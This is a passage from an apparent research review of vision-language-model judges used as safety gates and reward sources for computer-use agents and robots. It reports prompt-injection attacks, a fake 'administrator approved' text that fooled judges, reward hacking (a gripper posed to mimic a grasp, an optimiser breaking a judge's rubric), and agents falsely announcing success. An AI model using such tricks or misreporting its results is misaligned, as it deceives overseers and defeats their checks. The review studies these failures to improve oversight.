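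When the judge is fallible, the gate also involves a tradeoff between missing bad actions and wrongly blocking good ones. For any given information, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of wrong blocks. Ray shows that no threshold, combination of judges or extra layer of software can beat this limit without more information. A better judge using the same information can only get closer to it. For example, if a screenshot doesn't show whether a file is shared with other people, asking five VLMs about the screenshot won't reveal that either.

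Two agents can behave identically without a gate but react differently when a gate blocks them. One might stop, while the other tries a different harmful action. A developer therefore can't use recordings of an agent without a gate to predict how well a gate will work.

Ray's experiments on text agents show both problems. Attackers planted instructions in what the agent read, and without a gate the attack succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. A strict gate reduced that to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and success on the user's tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance. In another comparison on 389 tasks, the lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it.

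An attacker can also target the judge. At a fixed threshold, 8 of 11 judges had miss rates 20 to 60 percentage points higher after the addition of a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the request.

### Errors add up over a run

Suppose a judge wrongly blocks 2% of good actions, and an agent needs 20 good actions to complete a task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

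$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. For 50 actions it is about 64%. To keep the chance at 5% over 20 actions, the judge could wrongly block only about 0.26% of good actions.

Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that misreads one screen is likely to misread the next similar one. The chance of a wrong block in any given run could be as low as 2%, if all the errors fell in the same few runs, or as high as 40%, if no run contained more than one. Retries may not fix a wrong block, because a judge that has misunderstood the screen may reject every correct proposal, which ends the run. If each new proposal had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of three wrong blocks in a row would be only 8 in a million.

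Missed bad actions add up in the same way. If a fraction $q$ of proposed actions are bad and the judge misses a fraction $\beta$ of those, Ray gives the chance of at least one harmful action in $H$ steps as

$$R = 1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$$

again for independent steps. With 10% bad actions, a 5% miss rate and 20 steps, $R$ is about 9.5%. If every proposed action were bad, as might happen under an attack, it would be about 64%.

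A developer could set the threshold strictly enough to guarantee a low risk. Keeping the miss rate at $\delta / H$ for each step is enough to keep the risk below $\delta$ over $H$ steps, even if the steps are not independent. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, that means missing at most 0.25% of bad actions. But a judge whose scores for good and bad actions overlap may have to block nearly everything to meet that limit. Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 short requests, and at a target miss rate of 5% for a single decision, every judge had to block all requests to meet the guarantee. At a target of 10%, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of harmless requests. With more calibration examples, the thresholds could be less extreme.

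### Time and cost

How long the agent waits for a check depends on the judge. RoVer is fast because it is small and processes the camera images only once for all candidates. It scores ten candidates in 0.09 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.41 seconds if it processes the images again for each candidate. At a hundred candidates, the time rises to 0.62 seconds, which may be too slow for a robot in motion.

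Large judges take much longer. HomeGuard's 8-billion-parameter model takes about 10 seconds to reach a verdict, so checking each of 20 steps would add more than three minutes. The model it started from takes about 29 seconds. Comparing every pair of $K$ candidates, as Sudhakar and colleagues do, requires $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, or 45 for ten candidates, plus a predicted video for each candidate. RoboSafe reports only 0.15 seconds per step, against 0.13 without a guard. A call to a large VLM would take longer than the extra 0.02 seconds, so the reported time probably excludes that call.

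One way to save time is to check less often. Yuan and colleagues call their judge only two or three times per task, and each check covers a long predicted stretch of movement. However, nothing catches a mistake between checks.

Another option is to check only actions that are hard to undo. If 2 of the 20 actions in a run are hard to undo, a judge that wrongly blocks 2% of good actions has about a 4% chance of interrupting the run, instead of 33% if it checks all 20. The waiting time also falls to a tenth. Somebody then has to decide which actions to check, and checking only those that look dangerous isn't enough. Agents in the *OSGuard* tests did worst on tasks where they could overwrite or delete something, and an ordinary click on "Save" can overwrite a file.

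## The case for fixed checks over a learned judge

For many tasks, such as setting the 7:00 alarm, a short program can test the result directly. The test gives the same answer every time, takes almost no compute, and is unaffected by the agent's claims of success. Sceptics of learned judges argue that where such a test exists, a model that is often wrong should neither set the reward nor permit an action. Most of them would still use judges for other things, but would not let them make the final decision.

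The strength of this argument depends on how often judges are wrong. Several groups have measured this on recorded material, without training an agent on the verdicts.

### Failures in a working system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) makes the sceptics' argument from experience with systems that review contracts and rate code. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, and a program kept the version with the best score. The score often came from a language model acting as judge. These judges read text, not images, so the results apply to VLMs only indirectly.

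Wahi speaks of eleven kinds of failure, although the list has twelve entries, in four classes:

| Source of the error | Kinds of failure |
| --- | --- |
| The judge | It is too lenient; it ranks a trivial defect above a serious one; it rejects a correct explanation because the wording differs; it picks a score first and then justifies it |
| The scoring program | It fills in a default score when it can't read a reply; it crashes when the format changes; it rejects correct quotations for being too short |
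| The reference labels | A software bug reverses them; a badly written test case demands an absurd answer |
| The optimisation | The agent reads stored answers; it copies the judge's favourite vocabulary; the judge's instructions fit only the examples used for tuning |

Some of the judge's leniency came from misinterpreting flawed code rather than overlooking it. One code library contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive.

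Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its instructions. On the 15 directories used for tuning, the judge's scores matched the human scores exactly 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched 51.9% of the labels on the full set of 54 repositories. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated against those engineers labelled the other 39. If the tuning set was the 15 that engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, where some of the mismatches may be the labelling model's errors.

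Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules didn't improve agreement on the full set. Agreement rose from 23 repositories to 28 only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. The original instructions had produced agreement on 25, so the best version gained only three.

Wahi keeps the judge as an adviser and lets fixed checks overrule it. Over about 50 rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. A model that reviewed each change had approved six of the 13, but those six lowered the pass rate when the program ran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. For contract reviews with free-form answers, however, the pass rate comes from a language model's verdicts, so a rule that undoes any change that lowers the pass rate is only as reliable as those verdicts.

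### Computer-use runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of VLM judges on computer-use agents. It gave 27 models the records of 1,019 runs and asked whether each had succeeded.

Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks for websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, and other annotators checked them and kept about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks. Three people then went through every screenshot, thought and action of each run before giving a verdict. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers examined each of the others together and either settled the verdict or discarded the run, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took about 800 hours. The annotators counted a run as a failure if the agent answered a question from memory without checking, even when the answer was correct, which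 is stricter than many users would be.

Each judge received the task, the agent's written thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots. Sun and colleagues also report results for 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the three annotators had disagreed. About 70% of the hard runs are failures. The figures are percentages for seven of the 27 judges:

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
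| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0 | 99.1 | 54.9 | 31.4 | 2.5 |

Most judges err towards approval. Together, the 27 judges wrongly approve three failures for every success they wrongly reject, and the ratio is still about two to one for the strongest. About two-thirds of errors are approvals of tasks that the agent left unfinished. GPT-5.2 is one of the few judges that don't err towards approval, and it rejects more than a quarter of the successes.

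On the hard runs, a program that always answered "failure" would match the best judge's accuracy of 69.7%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the program would never recognise a success, while Claude Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of them. Still, it shows that a single verdict on a hard run is not reliable enough to trust.

The hard runs also account for about 86 of the roughly 105 errors made by Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge. On the remaining 735 runs it made about 19 errors, or fewer than 3%. The judge mostly fails where people also disagree. Any two annotators gave the same verdict 83.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, each person would be about 91% accurate, which is close to the best judges. Annotators probably share some errors, which would make their true accuracy lower. The comparison with people is relevant for tasks that have no fixed check. Where a fixed check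 exists, a sceptic can fairly say that the judge should be compared with that check instead.

More worryingly, the judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Using three final screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point, though the judges always had at least one screenshot, so this doesn't show that the images are useless. Relying on the agent's account is a problem because many failed runs end with the agent announcing success. A program that reads the stored alarms doesn't depend on that account.

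A majority vote of the top three judges gained only about one percentage point over the best single judge, because strong judges tend to be wrong about the same runs. Verdicts also changed 6% to 9% of the time when the same judge evaluated the same run twice with some randomness in its output.

*OSReward* measures verdicts on finished runs, so it doesn't show how well a judge would check a single action before the agent carries it out. It also doesn't compare judges with fixed checks on its own tasks, some of which are too open-ended for a fixed check. The newest judges in the paper are from spring 2026, and later models may do better.

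### Robot videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for robots in *RoboReward*. Their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot. A judge watches the whole video and rates the final result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task fully completed). The judge is measured by its mean absolute error, which is the average number of levels between its rating and the correct one.

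Public robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues made failures out of successes. They cut some videos short, before the robot had finished. For others, they changed only the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is to clean the pot. A smaller part of the data, from a project called RoboArena, contains real failures. People checked every label in the benchmark.

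The researchers tested 22 VLMs, including two that they had trained on about 45,000 such examples. Lower figures are better:

| Judge | Error, all videos | Error, RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B (trained for the task) | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B (trained for the task) | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
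| Qwen3-VL 8B (starting point for RoboReward 8B) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The 8-billion-parameter model came first, ahead of much larger general models, but its advantage is smaller on real failures. Training reduced its error by 0.227 over all videos and by only 0.079 on RoboArena. Leaving the artificial failures out of the 4B model's training data made its overall error much higher, at 1.450, and its RoboArena error very slightly lower, at 0.797. Part of the overall gain may therefore come from learning to recognise failures made by the same method as those in the benchmark.

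Accuracy also varied widely between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one group of videos and 1.491 on another. A developer with a new robot can't assume that a judge's average error will hold for that robot.

Lee and colleagues went further than most benchmark studies by testing whether a more accurate judge produces a better robot policy. In simulation, they saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error, and used each one to train a policy on three tasks. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. All the versions came from one base model, so the result is weaker evidence for choosing between different judges.

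They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the judges had not seen. They tested each policy 20 times:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the benchmark, and the differences between the two judges are large even for 20 trials. On the drawer task, RoboReward and the person differ by only two trials. A judge with an average error of two-thirds of a level was evidently accurate enough for training on these tasks, so a judge that is often wrong can still provide a useful reward.

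The tasks are short and each video gets one rating at the end, so the benchmark can't test whether a judge could follow a long task with many stages. The average error also doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict.

### Order, length and self-preference

A judge can also react to things unrelated to quality. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured three such effects in seven VLMs. The judge is given a video clip and a question that a blind or low-vision person might ask about it, and chooses the better of two answers. It sees each pair twice, once in each order. If it picks whichever answer comes second both times, it is responding to the order.

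To test order, Zhao and colleagues paired a reference answer with a version that contained a deliberate error. For length, they paired the reference with a padded version that had the same meaning and more than 100 extra characters. For self-preference, they paired it with the judge's own answer to the question. The figures for five of the judges are percentages:

| Judge | Chose the correct answer in both orders | Chose the same position in both orders | Chose the padded answer in both orders | Chose its own answer in both orders |
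| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2 | 25.3 | 4.1 | 73.3 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 34.8 | 30.6 | 80.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5 | 52.8 | 30.2 | 87.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 22.7 | 62.7 | 19.2 | 14.8 |

The two large commercial models rarely preferred padding, while MiniCPM preferred it most of the time. Order effects were strong in Qwen and Kimi, which matters for reward methods that compare two images. A developer can reduce this problem by asking in both orders and discarding contradictory answers, as VLM-AR3L does with its comparison model, but this doubles the number of calls.

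GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge in the study and also had the highest rate of self-preference, at 94.2%. That figure counts every time it chose its own answer over the reference, including any cases in which its answer was better. A strong model may quite often write a better answer than the one in the dataset, so the figure is an upper limit on the bias.

Self-preference would be a serious problem if a developer used one model as both agent and judge. *VIABLE* can't show whether self-preference occurs in that setup, because it contains no agent runs. A judge might recognise its own style in a written answer but not in a series of taps on a phone screen. However, the finding that judges rely on the agent's written thoughts gives some reason for concern.

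### Where fixed checks fall short

Supporters of learned judges reply first that most tasks, like folding a shirt neatly, have no test in code. Somebody has to write each check, and it works for only one task. It usually needs access to the live device, because it reads files or settings that a screenshot doesn't show. A developer with a large archive of recorded runs can't go back and read, for example, the alarms stored on each phone.

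Fixed checks also make errors, and Wahi reports several. One program tested whether an agent had quoted the right passage of a contract by dividing the number of words that the quotation and the reference shared by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The program accepted the quotation if $J$ was at least 0.5. Suppose the reference has 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter. Then $J = 18/40 = 0.45$, and the program rejects a correct answer. Because the program is deterministic, it will make the same mistake every time.

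Another program gave a default rating of 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read the judge's reply. An optimiser deleted the judge's entire marking scheme, which made the replies unreadable and turned every rating into a 3. These ratings happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's, so the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the broken version. In a third case, a data-processing bug labelled some illegal contract clauses as acceptable, and the optimiser removed correct tax rules from an agent's instructions to match the labels.

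Hand-written checks for agents have similar problems. Sun and colleagues compared their judges with the checks supplied by three older benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checks on close to 90% of phone runs but only roughly three quarters of desktop runs. They attribute the desktop disagreements mainly to lenient judges, but acknowledge that some of the checks are wrong. The judges' true accuracy is therefore probably somewhat higher than their agreement rate, though measuring how much higher would require human labels for the disputed runs.

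These examples weaken the claim that a fixed check is automatically trustworthy, but fixed checks still have an advantage over learned judges because they are much easier to repair. A developer can read the code of a faulty check, find the line with the threshold of 0.5, and change it. Wahi, by contrast, went through four rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions.

### Small judges trained for the task

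Another reply is that average figures for general-purpose VLMs understate what a specialised judge can do. RoboReward 8B is one such judge. Sun and colleagues trained two more, called OS-Shepherd, for computer-use runs. They had strong VLMs judge a large collection of runs and kept only those with nearly unanimous verdicts, which left about 97,000 training examples. A second training stage focused on failed runs that look like successes.

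Training raised the 9-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 76.7% to 86.1%, slightly above the 85.8% of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model about 44 times its size. On the hard runs, it caught 57.6% of failures, up from 14.1%. It remains less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it costs far less. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts needed for a modest training run would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with the small model.

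Its training set includes only runs on which all the strong judges agree. If they all make the same mistake about a run, that run enters the set with the wrong label. Discarding the disputed runs also removes many of the difficult ones.

*OS-Oracle* trains a judge for single actions and, much like RoboReward, generates its own examples of failure. It starts from correct steps and introduces typical mistakes, such as typing before clicking on the text field, clicking on the wrong element, or declaring the task finished too early. This produced about 150,000 wrong actions alongside 160,000 correct ones. On 738 steps with human labels, the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge beat proprietary models on phone screens, but across all platforms it was the best only among open models. When it checked an agent's actions on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, success rose from 29.2% to 31.0%, a small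 gain for 310,000 training examples. Evidently, a judge can be accurate on single steps and still leave most tasks unsolved.

### A fixed automaton that gets its facts from a VLM

Developers can use code for part of the task and a VLM for the rest. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a fixed automaton defines what counts as success, and the VLM only identifies which facts hold in each image.

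The automaton, called a reward machine, has a few states that record the agent's progress. For the task "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", it starts in a state where only the red box counts. Once the agent has the red box, it moves to a state where only the green box counts, and so on. Each change of state can give a reward. The VLM answers simple questions, such as whether the agent is picking up a red box, and never has to judge the whole task or remember what happened earlier. This resembles the household guard RoboSafe, in which a VLM supplies the facts and an ordinary program applies the logic.

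If the VLM wrongly reports a red box, a simple automaton moves on too early and never recovers. RM-VLM therefore keeps a probability for each state instead of committing to one. Let $b_t(u)$ be the probability that the automaton is in state $u$ at time $t$, and let $\tilde{L}$ be the facts that the VLM reports. The update uses the probability that the automaton moves from $u$ to $u'$ while the VLM reports $\tilde{L}$:

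$$C(u, u', \tilde{L}) = \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta(u, L) = u']\, P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$$

Here $L$ is a possible set of true facts, $P(L \mid u)$ says how likely those facts are in state $u$, and $\delta(u, L)$ is the state to which they lead. $P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$ comes from the VLM's error rates for each fact, which the developer estimates from some labelled runs. The new probabilities are

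$$b_t(u') \propto \sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\, C(u, u', \tilde{L}_{t-1})$$

scaled so that they add up to 1. The reward is the change in the total that the automaton has probably paid out so far:

$$r_t = \sum_u b_t(u)\,\alpha_t(u) - \sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\,\alpha_{t-1}(u)$$

where $\alpha_t(u)$ is the expected total up to time $t$ if the automaton is now in state $u$.

Suppose the automaton pays 1 when a drawer opens, and the drawer then stays open. The chance that it opens at a given step is 10%. The VLM reports an open drawer correctly 90% of the time and reports one falsely 5% of the time. When the VLM first reports that the drawer is open, the probability that this is true is

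$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

so the agent receives a reward of 0.67 instead of 1. If the VLM gives the same report at the next step, the probability rises to about 0.98 and the agent receives another 0.31. If the VLM reports a closed drawer instead, the probability falls to about 0.20 and the agent loses 0.47. A single false report therefore costs little, because later reports correct it.

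The program adds a second reward for progress through the automaton, using potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. It can also use GVL, the method with shuffled frames, to estimate how close the agent is to the automaton's next move. This estimate sometimes sped up learning but made little difference to the final results. The policy also receives the state probabilities, which indicate which parts of the task are probably complete.

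Parac and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in a grid world, a simulated robot scene and a 3D environment, with Gemma-4-31B as the VLM. The agents learned from recorded runs. The alternatives asked the same VLM about the whole task, either for its progress or for a verdict on success. The last column replaces the VLM's reports with the true facts. The figures are success rates in percent for six of the tasks:

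| Task | Progress estimate (GVL) | Success verdict | RM-VLM | Automaton with true facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid: visit three triangles in order | 31 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Grid: visit six objects in order of colour | 0 | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| Robot: open a drawer and a window | 63 | 73 | 98 | 98 |
| Robot: put a cube in a drawer | 6 | 2 | 87 | 86 |
| Robot: close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 10 | 9 | 53 | 97 |
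| 3D: collect three balls in order, avoid boxes | 18 | 18 | 56 | 58 |

RM-VLM beat both alternatives on all 12 tasks. Most of the tasks depend on what happened earlier, which a single image often doesn't show. When an agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle, GVL's progress estimates correlated at 0.54 with the true order of events. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Parac and colleagues split the run at the triangle and applied GVL to each part separately.

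Keeping the VLM's probabilities mattered where it was less reliable. For opening the drawer and the window, success was 98% with probabilities and 59% with an automaton that treated every report as true. The method couldn't make up for the VLM's poor recognition of a closed drawer or window in the task with the locks, where success was 44 points lower than with true facts. If a program can read the drawer's position, the sceptics' advice to use a fixed check still applies to that fact.

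The comparison somewhat favors RM-VLM, because experts wrote its automata while the alternatives received only a sentence. That may not matter much, since automata written by a language model were equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 attempts. A larger limitation is that the task has to break down into facts that are easy to see in an image, such as "the drawer is open." Nobody has a list of such facts for deciding whether a shirt is neatly folded.

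## What happens when an agent is trained on the judge's errors

Benchmarks such as *OSReward* test a judge on recorded runs. During training, the runs come from an agent that learns to produce more of whatever the judge approves, including failures that the judge mistakes for successes. A judge that is right about 90% of recorded runs can therefore be wrong about most of the runs it rewards during training.

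*Weblica* (2026), a system for training web agents, uses GPT-4o as its judge and relies on a test of how often the judge agrees with people. GPT-4o sees the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. Its verdicts were used as the reward and to choose which of an existing agent's runs went into a set of 51,700 for new agents to copy. The 88% agreement rate isn't enough to tell how many of those runs really succeeded, because that also depends on how often the existing agent succeeds.

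### How a 90% accurate judge can reward mostly failures

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly approves 10% of failures. In 1,000 runs there are 50 successes, of which the judge approves 45, and 950 failures, of which it approves 95. Its verdict is right in 900 of the 1,000 runs, but only 45 of the 140 rewarded runs are real successes:

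$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

This share is the judge's precision. If the agent succeeded half the time, the same judge would have a precision of 90%. False approvals are therefore most common among rewarded runs early in training on hard tasks, when real successes are rare.

If the next version of the agent copied the 140 approved runs, it would succeed 32% of the time, up from 5%. But the judge would approve all its runs, so the measured success rate would be 100%. The judge would also approve every failure instead of one in ten, because the only failures left would be ones it mistakes for successes. The judge's accuracy on the original recordings would still be 90%.

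Further training can make the agent worse at its task if a fake success is easier to repeat than a real one. Suppose a genuine attempt succeeds 60% of the time. Its average reward from this judge is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. A trick that the judge always accepts as a success gets a reward of 1, so an agent that maximises its reward will use the trick every time and never complete the task.

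GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, which turns the judge's mistaken approvals into strong training signals. A group of 64 failed attempts should produce no training signal, but this judge would approve about six of them, and each of those would get an advantage of about +3.

### Evidence from before VLM judges

People can be fooled in the same way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A VLM that receives images from a single camera has the same problem, since one image may not show whether the gripper is around the object or in front of it.

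Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised a policy against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. That later stage is over-optimisation. When they optimised by picking the best of many samples, the large model's score followed

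$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence between the two), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the true score would peak at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and return to 0 at $d = 10$. Larger reward models postponed the decline. A developer could stop training at the peak, but needs some measure other than the judge's score to find it.

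### Rewriting the judge's instructions

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a VLM as the only source of reward for Assemble-Nut, a task in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Averaged over five training runs, the judged reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. The VLM tended to report success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

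Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM's weights unchanged and searches for a better instruction before the agent starts training. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations of the task, with a label for each moment that says whether the task is finished. It cuts each demonstration off after every step, so a 50-step demonstration yields 50 clips. Most of these clips show an unfinished task, so successful demonstrations also provide examples of failure with little extra work.

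A second VLM then receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it improves

$$\hat{O}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

where the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects under instruction $p$, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it approves. The search makes 100 such attempts.

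The weight of 0.01 means that one percentage point of false approvals counts as much as 100 points of missed successes. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores exactly 1, the same as a far more useful instruction that recognises every success and wrongly approves 1% of unfinished clips. A search that reaches the "reject everything" solution rarely finds a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues run several searches with different starting points and different VLMs, and take the best result. Each search takes 1.5 to 4 hours, and they can run in parallel.

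On a can-moving task, the judge given the original instruction recognised every success but also approved 26.1% of unfinished clips, for a score of 0.749. At those rates, if an agent succeeded 5% of the time, about 17% of the clips the judge approved would show real successes. With the best instruction, the judge approved no unfinished clips and recognised 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007.

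The new instructions mostly describe what the finished task looks like, such as a mug fully under the coffee machine. Some are wrong about the scene but work better with the judge. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper changes how the stick looks to the VLM. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction fitted this closely to a few recordings could fail if the lighting or camera changes.

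A perfect score on the clips is also weak evidence that the judge can't be tricked, because every negative example shows a moment on the way to success. None shows, for example, a gripper posed in front of the can. The results of training are therefore better evidence than the scores.

In simulation, Gumbsch and colleagues compared sources of reward on four tabletop tasks, with ten training runs each. Agents trained with the true reward peaked at about 60% to 80% success. Agents trained with the original instruction or GVL's progress estimates solved some of the tasks some of the time, while those trained with RoboReward or an embedding-based judge almost never succeeded. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% and nearly matched the true reward on the mug-pushing task. It also helped on two tasks in another simulator, and it matched or beat the original instruction when used with a different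 learning algorithm. Repeated searches found different instructions, but agents trained with them reached similar success rates.

For a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the search used ten demonstrations. After about 100 episodes, the policy was 20% more successful than one trained with the original instruction, and as successful as one trained with a hand-written test of success. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and three training runs.

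RoboReward's failure in these simulations is surprising because it succeeded on a real robot in Lee and colleagues' experiments. It gives partial credit, so an agent can earn reward from near misses. This may partly explain the failure, but the robots, tasks and learning algorithms also differed.

### False approvals and missed successes

Demo2Reward assumes that false approvals do far more harm than missed successes. This is plausible when successes are rare. If the judge misses the only success in a group, every attempt gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group, but if it approves a failure, the policy learns to repeat it. The argument is weaker when the agent usually succeeds, because a missed success then penalizes a run that the policy should repeat.

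*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also gives a theoretical argument. It treats the VLM's reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. An earlier theorem splits the gap between the learned policy and the best one into two terms, one of which is a bias from this estimate. The bias has a smaller upper bound if the estimate is pessimistic, meaning roughly that it never overstates what a state is worth. A missed success keeps the estimate low, so the smaller bound still applies, but a single false approval can raise the estimate too far for the bound to hold. Because these are upper bounds, the argument shows that false approvals can do more damage than missed successes, not that they always will.

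Huang and colleagues tested this directly by making two flawed versions of an error-free judge. One stopped rewarding 20% of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a false reward of 0.1, once per location, across 20% of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more, but the two changes are so different that it is hard to say whether they were equally severe.

They also trained agents with real VLM judges in three games where the task's own reward is very rare. The judges were CLIP-style models that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on expert runs. Higher scores are better, and the rows with a VLM use the judge called Pixl2R:

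| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM reward with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| VLM reward with BiMI, plus bonus for exploring | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents trained with the plain VLM reward did worse in all three games than agents with no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key, the judge rewarded it for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores also stayed high when Huang and colleagues swapped the order of two subtasks, removed one, or put "do not" in front of the instruction.

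BiMI, their correction, pays at most once for each instruction $l$:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}\left[p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat{q}\right] - p(l),\; 0\right)$$

Here $p(l \mid \tau)$ is the VLM's score for the run so far, and $\hat{q}$ is a high threshold set from labelled examples. The last term, $p(l)$, is the share of steps in the previous round at which the judge marked the instruction as fulfilled. If the judge marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 30% of those steps, the reward for climbing the ladder falls from 1 to 0.7.

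BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid and, combined with the exploration bonus, gave the best result in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter it made the VLM reward slightly worse, and every agent with a VLM reward scored below the agent with no added reward, so reducing false approvals evidently doesn't make a poor judge worth using. Huang and colleagues warn that their tasks, which need long sequences of correct actions, may exaggerate the harm, because on easier tasks rewarding a partly correct run can help the agent explore.

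### One verdict on a well-chosen frame

VLMeg, a method from Liu and colleagues, reduces false verdicts by asking the VLM an easier question. Many robot judges are VLMs trained to output a precise progress score. Liu and colleagues object that this training takes a lot of labelled data and rules out the best proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't train. They also argue that VLMs are better at answering questions about pictures than at producing exact numbers. They say progress scores can work for fine-tuning a policy that is already competent, but not for training one from scratch.

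VLMeg therefore uses GPT-5.5 only to judge whether the task is complete, and has it judge at most one frame per episode. At the start of an episode, a video model adapted with 3 to 5 expert videos generates a video of the task succeeding from the actual starting position. If any of the agent's frames comes close enough to the end of that video, GPT-5.5 receives the most similar one, along with the first frame of the episode and the last frame of the generated video. Liu and colleagues call this choice of frame "gating", but "frame selection" is a better name here because the step doesn't check any actions. A second reward, for resembling the generated video, helps the agent reach states worth judging.

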